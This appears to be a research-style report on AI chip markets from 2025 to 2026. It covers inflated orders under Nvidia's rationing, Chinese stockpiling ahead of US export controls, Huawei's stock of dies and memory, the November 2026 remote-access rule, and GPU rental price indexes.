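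Lee and colleagues describe several occasions in the 1980s when computer makers expected a shortage of DRAM memory chips and orders shot up without any increase in consumption. Customers ordered the same chips from several suppliers, bought from whichever delivered first and cancelled the other orders. Hewlett-Packard later had a similar problem when it rationed its LaserJet III printer to resellers. It could not tell which orders were real, and lost millions of dollars on surplus stock and unneeded capacity when many were cancelled.

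Orders overstate demand more when there are several layers of buyers. A developer that needs 100,000 accelerators might ask three neoclouds for quotes, and each might then ask Nvidia for 100,000. Nvidia would see demand for 300,000 even if no neocloud had exaggerated. If each neocloud also doubled its order because it expected to receive only half, the total could reach 600,000.

### Prepayment and orders that buyers cannot cancel

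In the 1997 model, buyers still inflate their orders even though they cannot cancel, but the risk of receiving everything they ordered limits how much they inflate them. Suppose the ten companies above think the maker is equally likely to have only 100,000 chips or enough to fill every order. They must accept whatever it delivers, and each missing chip still costs them 4.

| Cost of an unwanted chip | Each company's order |
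|---|---|
| Nothing, because cancelling is free | no limit |
| 0.5 | 72,000 |
| 1 | 36,000 |
| 1.8 or more | 20,000, its real need |

If each company orders 36,000 chips, ordering one more would get a company an extra quarter of a chip in a shortage, worth 1. If supply is plentiful, it would leave the company with one unwanted chip, at a cost of 1. The two outcomes are equally likely, so a company gains nothing by ordering more. In this example, a faster product cycle that raised the surplus cost from 1 to 1.84 would end the exaggeration altogether, a much larger effect than it had on ordinary insurance.

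Some contracts allow smaller changes to an order as delivery approaches. Lee and colleagues describe one common form in which the buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, may change it by up to 30% four weeks later, and may change the new figure by up to 15% four weeks after that. The third forecast is binding. A company that first forecast 40,000 chips but needed only 20,000 could reduce its order to no less than 23,800, so it would have to buy at least 3,800 more chips than it needed.

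Prepayment makes inflated orders expensive even when supply stays short. A company that needs 20,000 chips at $40,000 each but orders 40,000 and pays in full has to find $1.6 billion instead of $800 million. At 15% interest and a nine-month wait, financing the extra $800 million costs $90 million, even if the seller later refunds it. This discourages neoclouds more than hyperscalers, which can borrow cheaply.

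Nvidia's customers had prepaid only $2.8 billion by July 2026, about 3% of one quarter's revenue, so prepayment can't have deterred large orders much. Some of Nvidia's other terms encourage them. Longer credit for financially strong customers cuts the interest cost of taking chips early, and revenue guarantees to neoclouds lower the cost of an unwanted chip. In the example above, a guarantee that cut that cost from 1 to 0.5 would double each company's order.

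Without the guarantees, some neoclouds might not have been able to buy chips they had customers for. According to SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* (2026), the main obstacle to new computing capacity was data centres in 2025, chip production by early 2026 and finance by the middle of that year. Nvidia seems to have become less generous since then. Dina (2026) reports in *'I don't even need you guys'*, citing the Wall Street Journal, that Nvidia had paused some deals by the end of August and that Huang told neoclouds in October to make their own customers pay upfront. Customers that have to pay upfront are less likely to reserve the same capacity from three companies.

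### Keeping chips from rivals

A company may also buy chips to keep them from competitors. This lowers the surplus cost in the newsvendor rule, because even an idle chip benefits its owner. If the surplus cost is 1 and keeping a chip from a competitor is worth 0.5, the order rises from 117,000 to about 124,000.

Buying chips to keep them from a rival only works if supply is fixed and the rival has no good substitute. If one of five cloud companies hoards chips to hold back another, the remaining three also benefit without spending anything. The motive is therefore more plausible for a chip maker that dominates its market, such as Nvidia, which according to Uko has reserved capacity at nearly every stage of its supply chain. Even in Nvidia's case, the motive is hard to distinguish from a genuine need for the parts. No public evidence shows that a cloud company has bought accelerators mainly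 to keep them from rivals, and one that left chips idle to do so would risk getting fewer from Nvidia the next time.

### Evidence of double ordering in 2025 and 2026

The clearest sign of a rationing game in 2026 comes from China. *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (Kwon, 2026) relays a Reuters report on the RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card that American export rules allow Nvidia to sell there. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million, and total Chinese orders passed 6 million. Nvidia could supply at most 3 million worldwide in 2027 and told some customers to expect 5% to 10% of their orders. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* puts the share lower, at 1%.

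A buyer that expects to receive a tenth of its order has a strong incentive to ask for ten times what it needs. These buyers may not have done so, since they have few other legal sources of Nvidia chips and their real needs may be very large. Still, the total is a poor measure of how many cards they would pay for if Nvidia could deliver them all. The case is also a weak guide to orders for data-centre accelerators elsewhere, where buyers have more alternatives and rationing is much less severe.

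The evidence for those accelerators is indirect. Dina reports that Huang told his finance team that big cloud providers planned to use other chips, which left Nvidia with more wafers and memory than it needed. This resembles the DRAM episodes, in which customers lined up several suppliers and later dropped some of them. But the cloud companies may have made honest forecasts and then found a better price elsewhere. The report is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's supply commitments, which grew by another $111 billion between July and October.

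*Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose* (Tangermann, 2026) relays speculation that Nvidia kept prices high to create the illusion of a shortage. High prices alone would instead shorten the queue by driving buyers away. To create a false shortage, Nvidia would also have had to hold back finished chips, but its stock of finished goods fell in the first half of 2026.

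Nvidia appears to check whether orders are backed by real customers. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, cites a report in The Information that neoclouds must list their customers and each customer's capacity needs before receiving an allocation. Nvidia can also take chips back if the data centre they were meant for falls behind schedule. The lists could help Nvidia spot when three neoclouds are requesting chips for the same developer, and the threat of losing chips discourages companies from ordering for sites that may never open. But Faisal links the rule mainly to new export controls on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Nvidia declined to comment, so the rule isn't proof that double ordering was common.

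Texas Instruments and Hewlett-Packard instead discouraged exaggerated orders by allocating scarce products according to past sales. That removes the reward for inflating an order, but a new neocloud has no past sales, and established ones would have a reason to keep buying in slack periods to protect their allocation.

Nvidia responds to doubts about demand by saying that customers are using what they buy. Kress said in August that its hardware was "fully utilized across every cloud we serve". She said the cloud industry had a backlog of more than $2 trillion in signed business, and she expected the five largest hyperscalers to spend nearly $800 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. Amazon and Microsoft have also said they are short of capacity rather than customers. Two integrators told Martin that they had seen no weakening in demand, and one said it was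 "nonstop" even without financial assistance.

Each of these companies benefits when demand looks strong, but full utilisation, if true, is good evidence that customers need the chips already running. Nvidia's sales are also of chips it has delivered, so they don't include phantom orders. Neither fact shows how much of the demand for 2027 is genuine, because that figure is based on customers' non-binding forecasts.

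Huang said Nvidia published its growth forecast for the next year partly to give customers and suppliers the same information. Lee and colleagues recommend sharing such information because it stops buyers from reacting to imaginary shortages. But when the shortage is real, a public forecast that supply will cover only part of demand confirms that Nvidia will ration its chips, which gives customers a reason to ask for more.

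The best test of how much buyers are over-ordering would be what happens to orders when the wait shortens. Hewlett-Packard learned how many of its orders were false only after it stopped rationing. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* describes growing questions about a possible glut in 2027. But in late November 2026, the wait for new B300 orders was reportedly still at least six months, so buyers with duplicate orders had little reason to cancel them yet.

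## Chinese stockpiles and American export rules

Chinese companies also buy accelerators early because the United States may ban later purchases. Since 2023 they have repeatedly ordered billions of dollars' worth of chips and memory before new export rules. Much of this never arrived, and they have probably put most of the rest to use. After a US rule of November 2026, sellers outside China offered thousands of B300s that had lost their intended users, while dealers in China were asking more than five times the American price for servers with the same chip.

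### Buying ahead of a ban

A buyer that orders late normally risks a longer wait or a higher price, but if a ban comes first, the buyer gets nothing. Under the newsvendor rule, this higher shortage cost justifies a larger order. A ban also reduces the loss from ordering too many chips, because a buyer that cannot get newer ones still wants the old ones. In December 2026, Shenzhen resellers had no B300s left, and buyers had to settle for H200s, H100s or even A100s, which date from 2020, according to *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026).

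Late-2026 prices suggest that even a small risk of a ban can justify buying early. Suppose a Chinese company could still legally buy a B300, including its share of the server, for $69,000. Holding it for six months would cost about $22,000 in lost value and interest if no ban came. If a ban did come, the chip might be worth $375,000 at Chinese asking prices. Buying six months early would pay off if the chance of a ban were above about 7%, or above about 16% if the resale price were half as high.

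Early buying also distorts sales figures. Suppose a company installs 10,000 accelerators a quarter and expects a ban in six months. If it buys 30,000 in each of the two remaining quarters, it has enough for six quarters. It would have bought the same 60,000 chips over those six quarters without a ban, but now its orders triple and then fall to zero. Sales in the first two quarters make Chinese demand look three times its actual level, and the lack of sales in the next four makes the ban look more effective than it is.

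How many purchases buyers can bring forward depends on how much warning they get and how much the maker can deliver. The October 2023 rule was due to take effect after 30 days, but the US government told Nvidia within a week to apply it at once. Controls on HBM, announced on 2 December 2024, gave buyers until the end of that month. In April 2025, the government gave Nvidia no grace period for the H20, though buyers had expected restrictions for months. The November 2026 rule took effect three days after its release, but The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had already reported that it was coming.

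### Orders for Nvidia's China chips

The United States began requiring licences to export Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China in 2022. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips but computed just as fast. In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. About $1 billion of that was for some 100,000 A800s due in 2023, and the rest was for chips due in 2024.

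The October 2023 rule banned both models. According to the Wall Street Journal, Nvidia had by then delivered that year's orders but might have to cancel more than $5 billion of orders for 2024. Tencent told investors in November that it had enough chips to develop at least a couple more generations of its Hunyuan model. Baidu also described its reserve as substantial. Both companies had an interest in reassuring shareholders.

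Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the H100's peak 8-bit speed. Its fast memory made it better suited to running models than to training them. SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia would sell about a million in 2024, equivalent to roughly 150,000 H100s. The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that Chinese companies ordered at least another $16 billion worth in the first three months of 2025.

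Nvidia's accounts make the $16 billion figure credible. In the quarter to April 2025, the company sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the licence requirement took effect and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. These amounts total about $15.1 billion, so the orders seem to have been close to what Nvidia planned to deliver, but buyers received less than a third of them before the licence requirement.

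The chip counts for the H20 in this table assume a price of $12,000 to $13,000 each.

| Order | Approximate number of chips | H100 equivalents | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800s for 2023 | 100,000 | 32,000 | reportedly complete |
| H20s, January to March 2025 | 1.2–1.3 million | 180,000–200,000 | about 350,000–380,000 chips before the ban |
| H200s for 2026 | over 2 million | over 2 million | small shipments by September 2026 |

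The H200 orders are different because they followed the lifting of a ban. President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow exports of the chip, and Reuters reported orders for 2 million chips at the end of that month. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, formally changed the policy two weeks later in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Nvidia's stock of about 700,000 H200s could not have filled all the orders quickly in any case.

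Permission to export did not lead to large deliveries. Washington takes 25% of the sales. *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that US conditions complicated approvals, while Beijing was hesitant to buy as China's own chip industry accelerated. *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reported in September that Nvidia's market share in China had been close to zero until it sent AI chips there under tightly controlled terms. Counting the 2 million orders as a Chinese stockpile would therefore have greatly overestimated its size.

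### Huawei's dies and memory

Huawei, which designs China's best-known accelerators, stockpiled parts instead of finished chips. Its Ascend 910B has one large processor die and four stacks of HBM. The 910C joins two of these dies and uses eight stacks. US rules have prevented TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020, but TSMC made many Ascend dies on orders from other companies before it cut off supply in late 2024.

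Two estimates of that number differ by almost half. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in March 2025 that government officials had told him of more than 2 million dies. That would be enough for a million 910Cs, or about 750,000 if a quarter failed during packaging, as he believed they did. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis put the number at 2.9 million, based on its supply chain research. It thought this was enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs in 2024 and 2025. Neither Huawei nor TSMC has published a count.

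Most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in Chinese stockpiles came from Samsung, and Chinese companies could buy it legally until the export controls of December 2024. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling it because they expected those controls, and that China had accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year. SemiAnalysis estimated that China had obtained about 13 million stacks in total.

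SemiAnalysis' two estimates nearly match. At four stacks per die, 2.9 million dies need 11.6 million stacks, leaving 1.4 million spare. Those would be enough for another 175,000 910Cs if other Chinese chip designers took none. If Huawei followed the production schedule SemiAnalysis described, it had used nearly all the dies and stacks by the end of 2025.

Teardowns confirm that Huawei was using the stocks. The research firm TechInsights took apart several 910Cs and found processor dies from TSMC and older HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, Bloomberg reported in October 2025. A few samples cannot show how much of the stocks was left.

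On paper, a 910C runs 8-bit calculations at about 0.8 times the speed of an H100. Allen's figures therefore imply about 600,000 H100 equivalents, and SemiAnalysis' imply about 1.2 million. These are about 3% and 6% of the 20 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates companies worldwide had bought by the end of 2025. The useful amount is probably smaller, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's and developers get a smaller share of the chips' peak speed.

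Memory is likely to run short before processors do, because the Chinese chipmaker SMIC can make replacement dies. In 2025, SemiAnalysis expected the memory maker CXMT to produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 910Cs. Bloomberg reported that Huawei was aiming for up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, including some from stock. At four stacks per die, Huawei would need 6.4 million stacks, almost twice what CXMT's output and the leftover foreign memory could provide. Huawei has announced its own HBM for newer Ascend chips, so its chip output in 2026 depended heavily on how much of that memory it could get made.

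### Limits on renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese developers could use Nvidia's best chips without importing them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent B300s to a company in Shenzhen that was not allowed to buy them. Renting capacity overseas was a substitute for stockpiling chips at home, but a change in American law could end that access.

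Nvidia restricted such rentals shortly before the government did. On 9 November, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia's partners had to reserve 51% of their overseas capacity for customers from outside China. A cloud company that rents 8,000 of its 10,000 accelerators to Chinese customers could meet the quota by withdrawing 3,100 from those customers. It could also keep all its Chinese customers and add about 6,300 accelerators for others, so such a quota can increase orders.

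A week later, BIS released the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It makes two changes that matter for chip stocks:

- Anyone sending advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
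- Exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whoever will use them, unless the buyer or its parent company has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter meets reporting requirements.

BIS will judge applications for remote access case by case, so the rule is not an outright ban. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or posts on social media. The agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the aim as preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI.)

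"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. It is 200 to 225 B300s, which fit in fewer than 30 servers. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one. Under Nvidia's quota, a cloud company with 10,000 B300s could rent 4,900 to Chinese customers, more than 20 times the threshold. Almost any cluster suitable for training a large model now needs a licence if a Chinese company will use it.

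The rule also applies to chips already abroad. Data centres that were providing this much computing power to Chinese companies before publication must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". An owner without a licence must therefore stop serving those companies or risk its future supply of American chips.

The rule on remote access to GPUs took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). As an interim final rule, it already applies, but BIS can revise it after public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. Some shipments already in transit have 30 days to arrive. The law firm considers several of BIS's statements about earlier rentals to Chinese companies open to challenge. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures two days before the rule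 took effect, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

On 26 November, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) adds that companies including Dell and Supermicro told buyers there that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. While it lasts, builders keep the finished servers meant for those countries or sell them to other customers, so some pipeline stock may become unsold stock even though the original buyers still want it.

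### A surplus abroad and a shortage in China

The same rule can cause a shortage in China and leave chips idle abroad. Suppose Chinese companies want 90 accelerators, have 50 at home and rent 40 in Malaysia, while customers elsewhere use another 60. If the rule ends the rentals, China is short of 40 accelerators and the 40 in Malaysia have no users, even though the world has as many chips as before and customers want the same number.

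Normally dealers would close such a gap by buying chips where they are cheap and selling them where they are expensive, but export rules make that trade illegal. The owners in Malaysia can sell only to customers the rules allow, and those customers may not need 40 more accelerators at the old price.

This appears to have begun within days. Three people told CNBC that an unusually large number of Nvidia GPUs were on sale, including thousands of B300s (Stan, 2026, *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). Two of them said the chips had been meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies. Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, attributed the surge directly to the rule. Data centres in Asia were also offering spare capacity to American buyers, which may have helped lower rents in the United States.

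Thousands of B300s are a small part of the market. Even 5,000 would equal only two or three days of Amazon's Nvidia deliveries that autumn. A marketplace also has an interest in publicising a large supply. But the surplus could grow as the February deadline approaches if many owners fail to get licences or decide not to apply.

Dealers in China were asking far more for an eight-chip B300 server than the roughly $550,000 it costs in the United States. The prices up to October in the table come from *倒卖B300*, an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), and are converted at 6.7 yuan to the dollar. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) gives the highest price.

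| Date in 2026 | Asking price in China | Multiple of US price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | $0.8–1.0 million | 1.5–1.9 | 财经杂志 |
| September | over $2.2 million | over 4 | 财经杂志 |
| 10 October | over $2.5 million | over 4.6 | 财经杂志 |
| 9 November | $2.8 million | 5.1 | Downing |
| 26 November | up to $3.4 million | up to 6.2 | Ferreira |
| 3 December | $3 million | 5.5 | 方 |

Downing gives this price for a "rack", but a full rack costs more than that even in the United States, so the price is almost certainly for one server.

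Prices more than doubled between April and October, before the November rule, so the rule can explain only the smaller increase that followed and any earlier buying in anticipation of it. Rents then moved as one would expect under the rule. 方 reports that B300 rents in China had risen by nearly 10% since mid-November, while the American rate had fallen from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19.

These server prices are what dealers asked, and few buyers may have paid them. Caijing followed a broker who spent two months in Shenzhen looking for B300s without completing a deal. He once joined 40 or 50 people waiting outside a hotel for a seller, and all of them turned out to be middlemen. Some supposed buyers were also fake. When dozens of brokers pass on the same offer, a few servers or buyers can look like many.

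Still, the prices suggest how valuable overseas rentals had been. At $3 million a server, each B300 costs $375,000. Spread over four years at 80% utilization, that is $13.38 an hour for the hardware alone, almost twice the full price of renting one in America. Few companies would consider paying that if they could still rent abroad or had enough chips of their own.

### How long Chinese stocks can last

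Chips bought before a ban can keep training models of the same size for many years, because finished accelerators wear out slowly. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty GPUs and GPU memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days, a rate equivalent to about 9% of the chips a year. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, half would still have been working after seven years.

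They become inadequate sooner if each new model needs more computing power. The time a fixed stock can keep up is

years = log(stock ÷ current need) ÷ log(yearly growth in need)

If a company has 100,000 accelerators and its largest training run needs 25,000, it can keep up for two years if that need doubles every year, but only one year if it quadruples. Serving users takes chips away from training, so a popular model shortens both periods.

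The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on a modest stock of 2,048 H800s in just under two months. The US had banned exports of the H800 fourteen months before the release. Several Chinese companies probably have enough chips to repeat a run of that size many times, but training the largest American models now takes far more chips.

No reliable count of China's total stock exists, but the estimates above allow a rough one. The A800s ordered for 2023 and the H20s sold up to April 2025 come to about 235,000 H100 equivalents. Huawei's foreign dies add 600,000 to 1.2 million. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If each of those 140,000 chips equals one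 H100, the total is between 1 million and 1.6 million H100 equivalents.

That leaves out the H800s, later smuggling and accelerators with Chinese-made dies, so the true figure must be higher. But it is less than the 1.7 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025, and many Chinese companies have to share the chips. If the world's total grew to about 50 million by October 2026, the same Chinese chips fell from 5–8% of it to 2–3%, even if all of them still worked.

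Chinese developers can therefore probably keep training models of the current size for several years. With existing stocks alone, they could probably keep pace with growth at the frontier for only a year or two. Huawei's stock of parts offers less protection because the company has already built most of the accelerators those parts were meant for.

### Do stockpiles defeat export controls or delay them?

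One view is that stockpiles seriously weaken the controls. Each round of rules came with enough warning for Chinese companies to buy large quantities of chips, which they used to keep training models while Chinese suppliers developed replacements. Huang has argued that the controls encourage Chinese alternatives that could compete with Nvidia. The strong models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai released in 2026 seem to support this view.

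But those models are poor evidence about stockpiles, because Chinese developers had other sources of chips too. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at Omdia, told AFP that Chinese companies were still training on advanced Nvidia chips, which they may have smuggled in or used in overseas data centres. A White House adviser said Moonshot had gained access to such chips in Thailand. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had used thousands of smuggled chips for its new model, a claim Nvidia called far-fetched. If these reports are right, the developers were getting new supply as well as using up old stock.

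Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, argued in January 2025 that export controls work with a delay. He was not surprised that DeepSeek had succeeded with chips it bought legally before the ban, because a ban limits later purchases and its effect grows as existing chips age and competitors expand. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that bans on advanced chips were a bigger problem for his company than money.

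The two sides disagree mainly about whether Chinese production can replace foreign chips before the stockpiles run out. A two-year stockpile would prevent a shortage if domestic suppliers could replace the foreign chips within two years, but if they needed four, the ban would cause a two-year shortage. Huawei's likely shortage of memory suggests that by 2026 replacements were not arriving fast enough.

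ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are among the Chinese companies most likely to have large stocks of chips, yet they ordered more than 3 million workstation cards in 2026. They may have inflated those orders, and their need for chips to serve users may have grown faster than expected. Even so, companies with comfortable reserves would have little reason to order so many. Stockpiles have therefore probably delayed the effect of export controls more than they have prevented it.

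But a delay may be enough. 方 cites a Reuters report that the same three companies have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips, which gives domestic suppliers the orders they need to expand. Trump has said that the United States might allow sales of Blackwell chips to China within two or three years, once newer hardware is available. If it does, Chinese stockpiles would need to last only until then.

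## Rental prices and unsold computing capacity

Rental prices are the best public evidence of how many running accelerators lack work, because owners with idle machines usually cut their prices. Inventories show only how many accelerators companies hold. In early December 2026, Nvidia's newer accelerators still rented for well above what they cost to own and run, so working capacity remained scarce. But prices for multi-year contracts had reportedly fallen 30% to 40% within weeks, which suggests that customers expected capacity to be much easier to find later.

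### Why rents fall when machines are idle

A cloud company can't save an unused hour of computing to sell later. It has already paid for the accelerator, so renting it out costs little beyond electricity. Each GPU in one of Nvidia's 135-kilowatt racks draws just under 2 kilowatts, which costs about 15 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even an owner that needs $4 an hour to recover its investment is better off renting out the GPU for $2 than leaving it idle. When every GPU is busy, owners can raise rents until some customers give up.

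A small change in capacity can change rents a lot. In a hypothetical market with 1,000 GPUs, customers want 900 at up to $12 an hour each, another 100 at up to $8, and a further 100 at up to $4. The highest rent that fills all 1,000 GPUs is $8. If owners add 100 more, they have to charge $4 to fill them all, so 10% more capacity halves the rent with no change in demand. Falling rents are therefore a good sign that spare capacity has appeared, but it is hard to tell from them how much.

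### Hourly, one-year and longer contracts

*On-demand* customers rent by the hour and can stop whenever they like. *Spot* capacity is usually cheaper because the provider can take it back at short notice. Some people also use "spot" for all short-term rentals. Prices for longer contracts are negotiated privately, and the customer typically pays about a quarter of the price in advance.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* explains that providers rarely change their on-demand prices. When demand grows, the machines sell out first and the posted price rises later. The share of on-demand machines in use is therefore a better guide to spare capacity than their price.

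SemiAnalysis considers the rent on one-year contracts the most sensitive price, because smaller companies sign them as well as large buyers that need more capacity than they have reserved. Contracts of four or five years mostly go to AI developers, which may rent 24,000 to 48,000 GPUs at a time. A neocloud can borrow against one of these longer contracts, so it has a reason to accept a lower rent.

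The rent on a two-year contract also depends on what people expect rents to be next year. If the one-year rent is $8 an hour and both sides expect it to be $5 a year from now, a two-year contract should cost about $6.50 an hour. If the one-year rent then drops to $7 and the two-year rent to $5, the expected rent for the second year has fallen from $5 to $3. Long contracts can therefore become much cheaper while chips are still hard to find.

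### The H100's fall and recovery

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a price history for the H100. The ranges cover the middle half of the prices it collected.

| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | – | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | – | $2.65–3.30 |
| April–June 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 |
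| October–December 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| April–June 2025 | $3.34 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | sold out | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | sold out | $2.10–2.70 |

The one-year rent fell by about 44% between early 2023 and October 2025, based on the midpoints of the two ranges. It then rose by almost 40% in five months, from $1.70 to $2.35, although most observers had expected it to keep falling as the newer Blackwell chips arrived.

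SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to both demand and supply. Coding agents, image and video generators, and freely available models all needed more computing power. Server makers raised prices by more than the cost of memory had risen, which led some cloud companies to delay or abandon new clusters. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. CoreWeave raised prices by 20% and extended its minimum contract from one year to three, according to gmays in *AI Compute Scarcity Emerges as GPU Rental Prices Surge 48%*.

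The composite index did not show the shortage, staying between $2.80 and $2.83 from January to March. It gives extra weight to the largest clouds and limits how far any one price can jump at a time.

Between January and October 2026, rents rose by about 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. The H200 and H100 have the same processor, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and the H100 has 80, so customers probably wanted more memory, which large models need a lot of, more than they wanted extra arithmetic.

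The rise was very uneven. BeInCrypto's *Nvidia’s Most Important Rental Chip Just Got 40% Cheaper* reported in late May that the H200's short-term rent had fallen from $7 to about $4 an hour in three weeks, according to Ornn, a company that compiles rents from completed deals. By 11 November, Ornn's figure was about $7.80.

### Why the indexes disagree

In early December, Ornn put the rental price of a B200 at $8.92 an hour and SemiAnalysis put it at $6.62, according to *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of a TechCrunch article. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a third figure, from an index it doesn't name. The B300 figures differ even more.

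| Chip and date | Source | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| B200, early December | SemiAnalysis | $6.62 |
| B200, early December | Ornn | $8.92 |
| B200, 28 November | EconoTimes | $9.52 |
| B300, early December | 方 | $7.19 |
| B300, 28 November | EconoTimes | $10.85 |

The indexes probably differ mainly because some use posted prices and others use completed deals. Ornn records what customers paid. SemiAnalysis surveys private contracts for most major accelerators, but includes the results in its composite index only for the H100. Its B200 index, the likely source of the $6.62 figure, uses only prices that SemiAnalysis collects from clouds and marketplaces. If a source misses an hour, the index carries that source's last price forward for a while.

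Posted prices lag when rents are rising, and customers may find nothing available at the lowest posted prices. The two B200 indexes fit this explanation. Three months earlier, Ornn's figure was $6.38 and SemiAnalysis' was $5.52, a gap of 16%. By December the gap had grown to 35%. If lag is the cause, the gap should shrink once rents stop rising.

Indexes also mix different products. A GPU in a large cluster with fast connections is worth more for training than one in a separate server, and contracts differ in length, location and included equipment. Indexes can therefore disagree about the size of a trend. 龙's figures put the B200's rental price in October 40% above its January low, while other figures show a rise of about 120% since the start of the year. Comparing an index with its own past is safer than comparing it with another index.

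Even the lowest of these rents includes a scarcity premium. The American price of about $69,000 per B300 GPU works out to $2.46 an hour over four years at 80% use. The earlier calculation assumed another 90 cents an hour for power, space, staff and profit. Doubling that to allow for a larger chip brings the total to about $4.25. A rent of $7.19 is 70% above that, and $10.85 is more than two and a half times as much.

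中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) similarly reports that a cloud company can recover the cost of its chips in about nine months. A B200 rented around the clock at $8.92 an hour brings in about $59,000 in that time, before electricity and other running costs.

### The price cuts of November 2026

On 24 November, SemiAnalysis told clients that "we are starting to see signs of a broader pricing cooldown" for Nvidia's chips, according to The Information, which Parekh quotes. Its main example was SpaceX, the rocket company, which also owns the AI developer xAI and rents out some of its data centres. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35%* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) gives the fullest account of the note. SpaceX had cut the rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips by 20% to 35%, from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. A few weeks earlier, SemiAnalysis had found that rents were still rising.

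The new price was about the same as the one SpaceX charged its largest customers, so small customers no longer had to pay extra. 董 reports in *合计700亿美元！SpaceX先后与Anthropic和谷歌签下大单* that Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and related equipment. That is about $11.46 per GPU per hour, within the new range.

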